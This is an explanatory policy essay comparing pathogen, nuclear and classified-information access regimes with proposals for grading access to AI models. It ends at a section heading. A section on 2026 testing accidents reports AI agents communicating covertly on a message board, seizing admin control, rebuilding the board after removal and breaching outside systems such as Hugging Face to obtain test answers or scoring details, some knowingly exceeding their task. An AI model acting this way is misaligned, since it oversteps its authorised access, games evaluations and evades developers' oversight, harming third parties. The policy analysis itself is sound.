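# Biosafety levels, security clearances and nuclear controls as models for AI access, and where the comparison fails

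## How access to pathogens, nuclear material, secrets and AI models is graded

A graded-access regime sorts hazards into levels and sets conditions at each level on who may work with them, where and how. Governments have used such regimes for decades to control dangerous pathogens, nuclear material and state secrets. More recently, researchers, companies and officials have proposed grading access to artificial intelligence (AI) models in the same way, so that studying a more dangerous model would require stronger credentials or a more secure workplace.

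Biosafety levels, security clearances and nuclear controls rely on different mechanisms. A high-containment laboratory keeps an organism from escaping, a security clearance is a judgement about a person, and a nuclear plant weighs its plutonium. A proposal to treat AI models like any one of these borrows its specific mechanism.

### Pathogens: biosafety levels

Biosafety levels (BSLs) are four sets of laboratory practices and equipment. A laboratory chooses one based on the organism and procedure. The levels exist to protect laboratory workers, the environment and the public, according to *Biosafety Levels*, a guide from the US Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR). Each level adds controls to the one below, and ASPR's *Biosafety Level Requirements* lists the additions.

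BSL-1 covers agents not known to consistently cause disease in healthy adults. Staff can work on an open bench, in a room that needs little more than a sink and a door. BSL-2 covers moderately dangerous agents. The laboratory restricts entry during work, and staff use a biosafety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure, for any procedure that might cause splashes or release an aerosol. BSL-3 covers agents that may travel through the air and cause potentially lethal infections. Staff do all work with the agent in cabinets and enter the laboratory through two interlocked doors. The ventilation draws air from clean areas towards contaminated ones and never recirculates the exhaust. An occupational health programme also monitors workers for infection and may offer them vaccines.

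BSL-4 is for agents that pose a high risk of airborne infection and life-threatening disease, with no vaccine or treatment available. The laboratory is either a separate building or an isolated zone within a building. Staff either handle the agent in a sealed cabinet or wear full-body suits with their own air supply, and they shower before leaving.

Biosafety levels are assigned to projects, so work on the same microbe can call for different levels. During the COVID-19 pandemic, US guidance allowed routine diagnostic testing of patient samples at BSL-2 but called for BSL-3 when a laboratory grew the virus in culture. The lead scientist sets the level with the institution's biosafety staff and biosafety committee, based on a risk assessment. They consider how the microbe spreads and causes disease, how small a dose can infect, how many species it can infect and how common it already is in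 the community. They also consider what the scientists plan to do with it and whether a vaccine or treatment exists.

In a draft of the fourth edition of its laboratory manual, WHO, the United Nations health agency, called it a misconception that a pathogen's risk group directly determines the laboratory's biosafety level, since the procedure and the competence of the staff also affect the risk. The standard American manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), also leaves the decision to the laboratory, because no single document could cover every combination of risk and precaution. BMBL is advisory, although its editors acknowledge that some people use it as a regulation. Its *Agent Summary Statements* recommend containment for work with particular pathogens, but only as a starting point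 for the laboratory's own assessment.

### Pathogens: the select agent rules

Biosafety levels specify how to contain an organism. They involve no official check on whether the person handling it might want to steal or misuse it. In the United States, separate laws require people to be screened before they can have access to select agents, which are pathogens and toxins on a federal list that only registered laboratories and individually approved people may hold. CDC and the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) jointly run the scheme, called the Federal Select Agent Program.

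The select agent list only partly matches the biosafety levels. Laboratories grow the tuberculosis bacterium at BSL-3, but it is not a select agent, so the program does not require background checks on the staff who grow it. Botulinum neurotoxin is on the list, but laboratories do routine work with it at BSL-2.

Control starts with the institution. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Registration and related security risk assessments*, nobody may possess, use or transfer a select agent without a certificate of registration, unless an exemption applies. The certificate covers one physical location and specific agents and activities, and it lasts at most three years. A laboratory must obtain an amendment before adding an agent or doing something new with one it already holds. It must also appoint a Responsible Official, who answers to the government for compliance. The government can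 make the certificate conditional on an inspection or on the laboratory's security, biosafety and incident response plans.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* also bars individuals from access until the authorities have approved them following a security risk assessment. "Access" includes the ability to gain possession of an agent as well as possession itself, so a person with a key to an otherwise unprotected freezer containing the agent has access even if he never opens it. Approval lasts at most three years, and the person must also have suitable education, training or experience.

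The assessment itself is narrower than its name suggests. It is an electronic records check by a unit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), as the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* explains, and it looks for specific disqualifying facts. These include:

- an indictment or conviction for a crime that carries more than a year in prison
- flight from justice, or unlawful drug use
- certain mental health adjudications or commitments
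- a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces
- unlawful presence in the country
- nationality of a state that the US government has designated a sponsor of terrorism, unless the person is a permanent resident

The authorities may also refuse a person whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of involvement with terrorism or of being an agent of a foreign power. Foreign scientists can otherwise be approved if they are legally in the United States. Few people are refused. The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) counted 18 people denied access in its annual report for 2024. For Tier 1 agents, which pose the greatest risk if misused, laboratories must also assess each worker's suitability themselves and continue to do so for as long as the worker has access.

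Cleaners, repair crews and visitors can enter without approval if an approved escort stays with them and can stop them from reaching the agent. The laboratory can also move the agent elsewhere or lock it up with extra protection such as an alarm.

The last control is the inventory. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Records* requires an entry for every select agent in long-term storage, listing its source, the quantity acquired, its location, and the names of those who took it out and put it back. The laboratory must also log everyone who enters the area and explain any discrepancy in writing. Living agents are hard to count because they multiply. Under the Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Inventory of Select Agents and Toxins*, working stock, meaning material in an ongoing experiment, needs no such inventory record, though it must stay in a registered place and only approved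 people may handle it. For toxins, which do not multiply, the laboratory records the quantity left in each vial after every use. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of theft, loss, or release* requires anyone who discovers a theft or loss to report it immediately to CDC or APHIS and to law enforcement, even if the material later turns up.

### Nuclear material

Nuclear authorities grade material by type and quantity. The thresholds appear in the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, a treaty adopted in 1979, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the same scheme in its recommendations. The materials of most concern are plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20% of the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 0.7%, and the fuel in most power reactors contains 3% to 5%. The table gives the thresholds for material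 that has not been in a reactor. For uranium, the weights are of the uranium-235 it contains.

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium, 20% uranium-235 or more | 5 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium, 10% to under 20% | None | 10 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
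| Uranium, above natural but under 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |

The treaty sets a level of protection for each category of material stored during international transport. Category III material must be kept in an area with controlled access. Category II material needs constant surveillance and a physical barrier with few entrances. Category I material needs the Category II protections plus guards in close communication with a response force, and only people whose trustworthiness the authorities have established may enter. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a background investigation for people who work with Category I quantities at the sites it licenses.

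US rules also deal with mixtures, through a weighted sum:

formula grams = uranium-235 + 2.5 × (uranium-233 + plutonium)

Category I begins at 5,000 formula grams. Uranium-235 counts only if it is in highly enriched uranium, and each gram of plutonium counts as 2.5 formula grams. A site with 3 kg of such uranium-235 and 1 kg of plutonium therefore holds 3,000 + 2,500 = 5,500 formula grams and falls into Category I, although neither material would put it there alone.

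Guards and fences are there to prevent theft. Material accounting, the measuring and recording of nuclear material so that a missing quantity shows up, is there to reveal it. An operator divides a plant into areas, measures what enters and leaves each one, and at intervals stops to measure everything inside. The quantity of interest is "material unaccounted for" (MUF):

MUF = (opening inventory + receipts − removals) − closing inventory

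Suppose an area starts the period with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg. It should then hold 90 kg, so if the measured closing inventory is 89.7 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 0.3 kg. The missing material may not have been stolen, because scales and chemical assays have errors and some material sticks to pipes and filters. The operator therefore estimates the standard deviation of the MUF from the combined measurement errors, and investigates when the MUF is too large for those errors to explain easily.

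The IAEA uses these accounts to check that governments with inspection agreements are not diverting material to weapons. Its inspectors take their own measurements and use seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. They aim to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb (8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium). If the material is unirradiated, the goal is to detect this within about a month.

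### State secrets

Governments grade secrets by the damage that disclosure could do. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets three levels for the United States. Information is Confidential if its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. An official with classification authority chooses the level when first classifying the information, and must be able to identify or describe the expected damage. Anyone who later quotes or summarises the information carries the marking over to the new document.

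Information about nuclear weapons design is an exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, it is secret from the moment it exists until the government decides otherwise.

A security clearance is a government's finding that a person may be trusted with classified information up to a stated level. In the United States, an agency or contractor has to sponsor the application for a job that needs a clearance. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, employers, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. Investigators check records and, for the higher levels, interview people who know the applicant. An adjudicator then weighs the results under 13 guidelines, which cover matters such as foreign influence, finances and criminal conduct. This decision takes far more judgement than the FBI's records check for select agents. Eligibility is also narrower, because the government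 reserves clearances for US citizens and grants other people only limited access, in exceptional cases.

To see classified information, a person with a clearance must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need-to-know, which means that their current task requires the information. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance who studies one country's navy has no claim to read Top Secret files on a satellite programme. Whoever holds the information must establish that the recipient needs it. For the most sensitive subjects, agencies add compartments, each with its own list of people allowed access.

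Agencies keep classified papers in approved safes and rooms, and run separate computer networks that record who opened what. Anyone who learns of a possible loss or unauthorised disclosure must report it, and the agency then opens an inquiry. Agencies discover some leaks only when the information appears in public or counter-intelligence officers find a spy.

### AI models

AI has no settled regime of this kind, but it does have a fairly common vocabulary. Training a large AI model produces a file of numbers, the model weights, and anyone who has that file can run and alter the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Others withhold them and offer hosted access, which lets people use a model on machines belonging to its developer or a trusted party without receiving the weights. Someone who types a question into a public chatbot usually has the most limited form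 of hosted access.

Developers also safeguard deployed models by training them to refuse certain requests, filtering their inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts for misuse. An outsider's test may therefore measure a model together with its safeguards. A researcher who wants to know what the model could do without them needs more access than the public product provides.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts outside evaluators' access into three levels of depth. The paper comes from the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, and had support from Google, which develops frontier models itself. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts.

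**Black-box access** lets a researcher send queries to the model and read the answers, with only basic documentation. The researcher can test the model, record what it refuses and look for prompts that get around the safeguards. But they can try only a limited number of prompts, and their choice of prompts affects the results. They also cannot see the model's internal workings, so they can easily misjudge why it gave an answer.

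**Grey-box access** adds a partial view of the model's inner workings. The researcher may see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each fragment of text, or the raw reasoning the model writes before it answers. Developers may also share the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's first message) and details of the model's training and their own test results.

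Hurel and colleagues also put fine-tuning at this level. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on examples the researcher chooses. It matters for elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to draw out what a model can do. If a model fails a chemistry test, the researcher can train it on similar problems to see whether it already had the ability. If it refuses to take the test, the researcher can train it to stop refusing and then measure how well it does.

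**White-box access** covers the weights, the architecture, the training data and the developer's internal documents. A researcher can follow the activations, the values that pass through the network as it runs, and look for patterns that accompany deception or a particular skill. The researcher can also change the weights directly, switch off a safety control, or search the training data for the questions in a test. Hurel and colleagues judge that this level probably gives the most accurate assessment of risk, but that each step up in access also carries a greater security risk.

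A researcher can have deep access to a model without having its weights, because a developer can let them read activations or fine-tune the model through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's machines. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, allow for this by describing access along three lines: which part of the model someone can reach, what they may do with it (sample outputs, inspect, fine-tune or modify), and which group they belong to. The groups run from the company's own staff through governments, trusted auditors and research communities to the general public. Black-, grey- and white-box access are best read as rough bands, since Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson also doubt that access forms a neat ladder. They point out that usefulness need not rise evenly from one step to the next, and that a user can sometimes extract information about one component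 through access to another.

Who may study an AI model, and how deeply, is largely up to its developer. Some developers tie security measures to grades of capability, as Anthropic did with its AI Safety Levels, but no outside body assigns a grade that determines this access. In the European Union, companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including, where appropriate, versions of the model without safeguards. The code doesn't define "sufficient". Hurel and colleagues report that policies range from considerable openness to almost no outside access to unreleased models. The controls they propose for evaluators include need-to-know restrictions and time limits on access, both also used for state secrets.

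The table compares the regimes, with separate rows for biosafety levels and the select agent rules. The entries on the select agent rules describe US practice, as do the entries on eligibility in every row except the one on AI models.

| Regime | What it controls | Who sets the level, and when | How loss is noticed | Who is eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety levels | Work with an organism: rooms, equipment and procedures | The lead scientist, biosafety staff and committee, through a risk assessment of the project | Health monitoring of staff, which can reveal an infection | Trained staff whom the laboratory admits; no government background check |
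| Select agent rules | Possession, use and transfer of listed pathogens and toxins | The government, by listing the agent and registering the laboratory before work starts | Inventories, entry logs and inspections; staff must report theft or loss at once | People with a legitimate need who pass an FBI records check; foreign nationals can qualify |
| Nuclear material | Plutonium, enriched uranium and similar material | Treaty and regulators fix thresholds in advance; the operator's measurements give the category | Material accounting, supported by seals, cameras and guards | For Category I, people who pass a background investigation |
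| State secrets | Information, and the documents and networks that hold it | An official with classification authority, at the original decision to classify | Access records, reports by staff, counter-intelligence, or publication | Cleared people with a need-to-know and a signed agreement; citizens, with narrow exceptions |
| AI models | Queries, internal data, fine-tuning and the weights | Mostly the developer, often around the time of release; no common scale | The developer's own logs and monitoring, or the appearance of the weights elsewhere | Whomever the developer accepts; anyone at all, once it publishes the weights |

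## The case for grading AI models like pathogens and nuclear material

Supporters of graded access for AI want the controls on a model to increase with the harm it could do. Developers adopted this idea first, for their own models. By late 2026 some politicians wanted the US government to take over the grading. According to *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026), Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wanted the government to regulate frontier models (the most capable of their time) like nuclear weapons and airplanes.

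### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic said were loosely based on biosafety levels.

ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful potential for catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities. Such a model might give instructions for making a biological weapon, but the instructions would be too unreliable, or too similar to what a search engine finds, to help much. Anthropic rated its own models ASL-2 at the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that would show a limited ability to act on their own. Anthropic left the higher levels to be defined later.

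Each level set conditions for protecting the model from theft and for releasing it. Anthropic committed to testing a model during training each time the effective computing power used to train it had grown fourfold. It also promised to pause if a model was about to reach a level whose safeguards were not ready.

Anthropic borrowed the biosafety system of ranked levels, each linked to a set of precautions. But a biosafety level is assigned to a project, whereas an AI Safety Level (ASL) was originally assigned to a model, regardless of what anyone planned to do with it. In October 2024 Anthropic began using "capability thresholds" to describe what a model could do and "ASL" to describe the safeguards required at a given threshold. This brought the term closer to its biological original, because "BSL-3" also names a set of practices and equipment.

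The levels mostly governed how Anthropic protected a model's weights and what it blocked in the public product. One provision of the ASL-3 rules also affected researchers, because it allowed Anthropic to give trusted users a version with reduced safeguards if other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, offered equivalent assurance.

Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, so it chose the stricter level as a precaution.

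Anthropic comprehensively rewrote the policy in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. It built the new version around Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its plans for safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers its models pose. It also dropped its promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company judged the models against thresholds including CB-2, which covers help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

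Other developers wrote policies of the same kind. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared twelve of them as they stood in 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that each included thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security measures for weights and restrictions on deployment. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse in weapons development, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

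A model reaches the "Critical" cybersecurity level on OpenAI's scale if it can find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems by itself, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that when OpenAI could not rule out this level for a model in development, the company isolated its test environments, restricted the model's network access, strengthened the encryption of the model's weights and paused any work on the model that fell short of the new rules. OpenAI confirmed the Critical grade on 1 September.

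### A hazard scale set by government

Anthropic's retreat from its promise gives supporters of regulation an argument for a scale that binds every developer. A company can change a scale it wrote itself, and if it pauses alone, it may fall behind a less careful rival.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which was circulating by 17 November, is a detailed proposal for such a scale. The document is unsigned, so its political support is hard to judge. Its main criticism is that companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. Under the framework, the United States would treat AI as it treats nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens and weapons systems: "the government defines the hazard", independent examiners verify the safeguards, and companies that hide known risks face consequences.

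Federal agencies would write the scale together, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, and each level would have required safeguards. The agencies would test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months, with a plan to implement it.

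One of its two models is the Department of Energy's system of hazard categories for nuclear facilities. These categories are about accidents, unlike the nuclear material categories in the treaty on physical protection, which are about theft. An accident at a Category 1 facility could have significant consequences beyond the site. At a Category 2 facility the serious consequences would stay within the site, and at Category 3 they would stay close to the work. The operator categorises the facility, largely by how much radioactive material it holds, then analyses what could go wrong and submits the analysis to the department for approval.

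The other model, the CDC's biosafety levels, fits the proposal less well because each laboratory chooses the level for its own project. Anthropic's self-grading was closer to this than a mandatory federal scale would be. The select agent rules are a better precedent because the government lists the regulated pathogens and a laboratory cannot exempt its own stock.

Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards during development. The framework has no rule on which outside researchers may study a model, or how deeply, though its hazard levels could be the basis for one.

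### The steps of the argument

The argument for government grading starts with how severe the harm could be. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) likens AI to nuclear technology in its consequences rather than its physics, because some failures of either could be catastrophic and irreversible. Biology is the main worry after cybersecurity. In the Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, said he expected that within a year there would be either another disruption on the scale of that summer's AI hacking or "a real societal-scale bioweapon incident".

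That is a forecast, and the record so far is milder. Several proposals define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law firm Baker Botts noted in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (November 2026) that no incident the leading developers had recently disclosed involved widespread deaths or damage above $1 billion. Even people who doubt that machines will go rogue can accept the premise. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a sceptical essay in Breakthrough Journal that disclaims any expertise in AI, expresses doubt that AI agents act on motives of their own, but accepts that software can do terrible damage in the hands of governments or criminals without being autonomous.

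If some AI models could do serious harm and most could not, a uniform rule would be too weak for the dangerous models or too burdensome for the rest. Grading would match the controls to each model's risk. A low-risk model might need no special controls, much as BSL-1 work needs very few. Anthropic has suggested another way to spare most developers. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's proposed rules would cover only developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Those limits are easy to check, but they depend on a company's size, which is only an indirect measure of how dangerous its models are.

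Supporters argue that someone other than the developer should set the levels, because a developer loses money when it rates its own model as dangerous. But government involvement alone does not produce a common scale. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The administration finalised its testing framework by the start of August but kept it confidential, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Companies do not have to take part, and neither they nor the government has to publish the results, so outsiders cannot tell what standard a model has met. Under the November framework, the agencies would have to publish the scale.

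Someone still has to check that companies follow a published standard. The Pentagon stations inspectors in its contractors' factories, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. The framework's examiners would have a similar role. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also favours evaluators inside the companies, with "employee-like access". His 30 November outline for federal legislation included mandatory safety thresholds and government authority to block unsafe models.

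Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, instead wants the National Security Agency (NSA) to review models before release. He argues that private testing organisations can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, as MeriTalk reported in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days for each review, extendable once by another 30. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

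Finally, a company could face civil liability and penalties under the framework if it knowingly concealed a serious risk, recklessly disregarded warnings or misrepresented what its system could do. These penalties appear in the part on AI for high-risk military and intelligence work, and it is unclear whether they would also apply to civilian models. If they would not, much of the scale would depend on examiners who can report a failure but have no stated power to punish it.

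| Proposal or policy | Who sets the standard | Who checks the model | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal agencies, through a published hazard scale | Federal examiners inside the company | Impose civil penalties for concealed or disregarded risks, at least in defence work |
| American AI Security Act (MeriTalk) | Commerce Department, with the Defense Department and the NSA | The NSA, before release | Generally make release depend on following the NSA's recommendations |
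| Anthropic's draft bill (Baker Botts) | Congress sets the threshold of harm; developers publish safety plans | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Ask a federal judge to halt a model that poses a near-term catastrophic risk |
| June 2026 executive order (CBS News) | The White House, in a confidential framework | The government, if the developer agrees | Nothing mandatory |

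Lau, Frame and colleagues wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (1 December 2026) that it was still unclear what form any AI legislation would take, although Democrats had just won majorities in both chambers of Congress.

### Keeping model weights from spreading

Nuclear policy also offers a model for limiting how many people hold a dangerous technology. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed non-proliferation for AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed Scale AI, which supplies training data. They argued that states share an interest in keeping the most dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors, as they do with weapons of mass destruction.

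Under their plan, governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track fissile material, to keep the chips from smugglers. Developers would protect model weights from theft, build safeguards into the models they offer to customers, and check the identity of users who need hazardous capabilities for legitimate work.

The weights matter because the other protections depend on controlling them. A developer that hosts a model can filter requests and close a suspicious account, but someone who holds the weights can run the model without those filters and train it to stop refusing. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a Harvard study of possible AI-enabled terrorism, said that a developer who controls every point of access can make a model very secure against consistent misuse. He said open-weight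 models are hard to safeguard, and he expected a major attack to involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one.

Theft could undo the policy even if no developer published its weights. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies, though he cites no specific theft. He also thinks members of both parties would support a law requiring better security.

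Non-proliferation would restrict researchers less than it may sound, because it concerns who holds the weights. It could rule out sending the weights to a university but still let researchers there study the model, even in depth, through hosted access.

### The testing accidents of 2026

The strongest recent evidence for tighter control comes from the developers' own tests. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) broke into real computer systems unrelated to their assignments. The Harvard Gazette reported that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had broken into hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia.

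The best-documented case is OpenAI's, described in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #79*. From May, agents in separate cybersecurity tests began leaving messages for one another, apparently after researchers forgot to give one of them a file it needed. Some agents then gained administrative control of internal company systems. OpenAI found out on 4 July, when a change made by the agents caused a service outage. The company withdrew their privileges, repaired the system, removed the message board and continued training. Within days the agents had set up another board, and between 11 and 13 July they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

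Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. In an independent investigation published in August, METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. According to the Center for AI Safety, the agents were trying to steal the answers to a test, whereas METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. Records of their reasoning suggest that some of them recognised they were going beyond the task and continued.

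On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, some as far back as April, according to the Anadolu Agency. One breach affected 15 systems. In September it disclosed a fourth incident. Later that month, OpenAI reported that its agents had also probed US government websites, and it paused the training of its most capable models.

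Critics have blamed such incidents on bad programming and poor security, according to Breakthrough Journal. They may be right, but that does little to weaken the case for containment rules, because biosafety rules also exist largely to stop ordinary mistakes from becoming disasters.

### How the accidents compare with laboratory escapes

In 2004 two researchers at China's National Institute of Virology in Beijing caught SARS, a coronavirus disease that had caused an international outbreak the year before. Chinese investigators concluded that staff had moved the virus from a high-containment laboratory to an ordinary one because they believed it was inactivated. Nine people fell ill and one died, the mother of one of the researchers. The CDC made a similar error in 2014. Staff at its Atlanta headquarters sent anthrax samples from a BSL-3 laboratory to less protected ones after a procedure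 that might not have killed all the bacteria. Dozens of employees may have come into contact with live anthrax, though none became ill.

Staff in Beijing and Atlanta thought a sample was harmless, and staff at the AI companies thought a test environment was isolated. In each case, people handled a hazard with weaker precautions than it needed because they trusted an earlier safeguard that had failed. Outsiders also helped reveal some of the failures. The Beijing outbreak came to light through hospital patients, and the victim of the July attack disclosed it before OpenAI knew of its own role.

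Unlike a virus, though, the AI agents searched for gaps in their containment. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices for handling incidents in AI training and testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. A biosafety officer can check a room against a list of known escape routes, but an AI developer also has to consider routes that nobody has thought of. To look for them, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its own test systems, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

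The harm from AI has been smaller so far. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, as Matthew Meselson and colleagues established in *Science* in 1994. An infection can also keep spreading after the laboratory closes. OpenAI's agents depended on computers that the company controlled, so it could shut them down once it knew what they were doing. It could not do that if an agent copied a model's weights to an outside machine, one of the dangers specifically named in the October practices.

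The Soviet authorities blamed the Sverdlovsk deaths on contaminated meat, and Russia did not acknowledge the military's responsibility until 1992. Mandatory reporting is meant to prevent such concealment. A US laboratory must immediately report any release of a select agent beyond its primary containment, even if nothing leaves the building. If a similar rule had applied to AI, OpenAI would have had to report the events of 4 July, a week before the attack on Hugging Face. An outside inspector might then have asked whether it was safe to resume training. The October practices cover reporting and define both a "control incident" and a near miss, but they are voluntary.

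### Containment and access

The 2026 accidents support rules on how developers contain models during tests more clearly than they support rules on who may have access to a model. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from a faulty test environment while the company's own staff were running the tests. Those staff would presumably have passed any background check, so stricter vetting would not have fixed the environment.

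OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access. It runs them in isolated virtual machines, cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet and monitors every internal use that involves tools. The October practices call for "least-privilege access", but they use the phrase to mean limits on what an agent can reach, not on which people may study it. These remedies resemble the precautions of a biosafety level and have little in common with a security clearance or the FBI's records check for select agents.

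Containment rules can still affect outside researchers, because a biosafety level applies to the work wherever someone does it. A university that wants to grow the tuberculosis bacterium needs a BSL-3 laboratory just as a company does. By the same reasoning, an outside group that tests a model's hacking skills on its own computers should have to isolate those computers to the same standard as a developer. If the group uses hosted access, most of that responsibility falls on whoever runs the machines.

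A scale built on this principle would differ from the usual order of black-box, grey-box and white-box access. The agents in the July attack could act on other computers, and that ability made the tests hazardous. A researcher who reads a model's activations needs deep access, but the model may have no tools or network connection. Another researcher may see only the model's answers while testing it as an agent with tools and a network connection. The second study needs much stronger containment, though the first needs strong protection against theft if it involves the weights.

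Outside evaluators have already lost some access because of the accidents. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations while it improved its security. Common containment standards might help, since an evaluator could then show that its test environment was safe instead of waiting for the developer to decide.

Evidence of deliberate misuse bears more directly on who should have access. University of Cambridge research cited by The Irish Times found that Boko Haram militants had used several commercial AI tools, including for weapons engineering. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now vet users who want certain advanced capabilities, but vetting would not catch everyone. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had shut down several potential attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to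 CBS News. A check of credentials alone might have let these scientists through, because people with scientific training are the most likely to qualify for access to a model's biological capabilities.

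## The case against the comparison, and the case for borrowing only parts of it

Most critics of the comparison accept that some AI models could do serious harm, but doubt that rules designed for microbes, plutonium or secret files would prevent it. Other researchers would borrow only particular practices from the older regimes, such as need-to-know rules or incident reporting.

### The argument from missing conditions

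The critics' general argument is that graded-access regimes work because certain conditions hold, and that AI does not meet those conditions. They conclude that a government that copies such a regime for AI will get its drawbacks, such as delays and the exclusion of capable researchers, without its protection.

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) describes the non-proliferation regime as essentially an export cartel, which supplies nuclear material to countries that want energy and withholds it from countries that want weapons. A cartel works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. Horowitz and Kahn find nothing in AI equivalent to plutonium or enriched uranium. Advanced computer chips come closest, but the paper cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China despite tight export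 controls.

Four differences between AI and the older hazards matter most to the dispute:

- A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so nothing goes missing.
- Developers and regulators often do not know how dangerous a model is until someone tests it.
- The access that a researcher needs to study a model's safeguards can also help an attacker remove them.
- AI researchers are numerous and work in many countries, so a citizenship rule or slow vetting could shut out many people who do useful safety work.

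These differences affect some regimes more than others, so the argument needs to be checked against each one separately. Nuclear accounting, for example, relies on a theft leaving a shortfall, but security clearances have long had to protect files that spies could photograph and put back.

The objection is also too strong if a regime can work in part. Horowitz and Kahn reject the idea that export controls could lock a technology down completely, but they say that controls give a country time before its competitors catch up. That delay may be worth having if developers use it to fix a weakness.

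Horowitz and Kahn write about whether governments can stop AI from spreading around the world. A rule on who may fine-tune one company's unreleased model has a much narrower aim. The company controls access to that model's capabilities as long as nobody steals the weights or publishes an equally capable model. The lack of an AI counterpart to plutonium is therefore a serious problem for global non-proliferation but a smaller one for conditions on hosted access.

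### How pathogens differ from AI models

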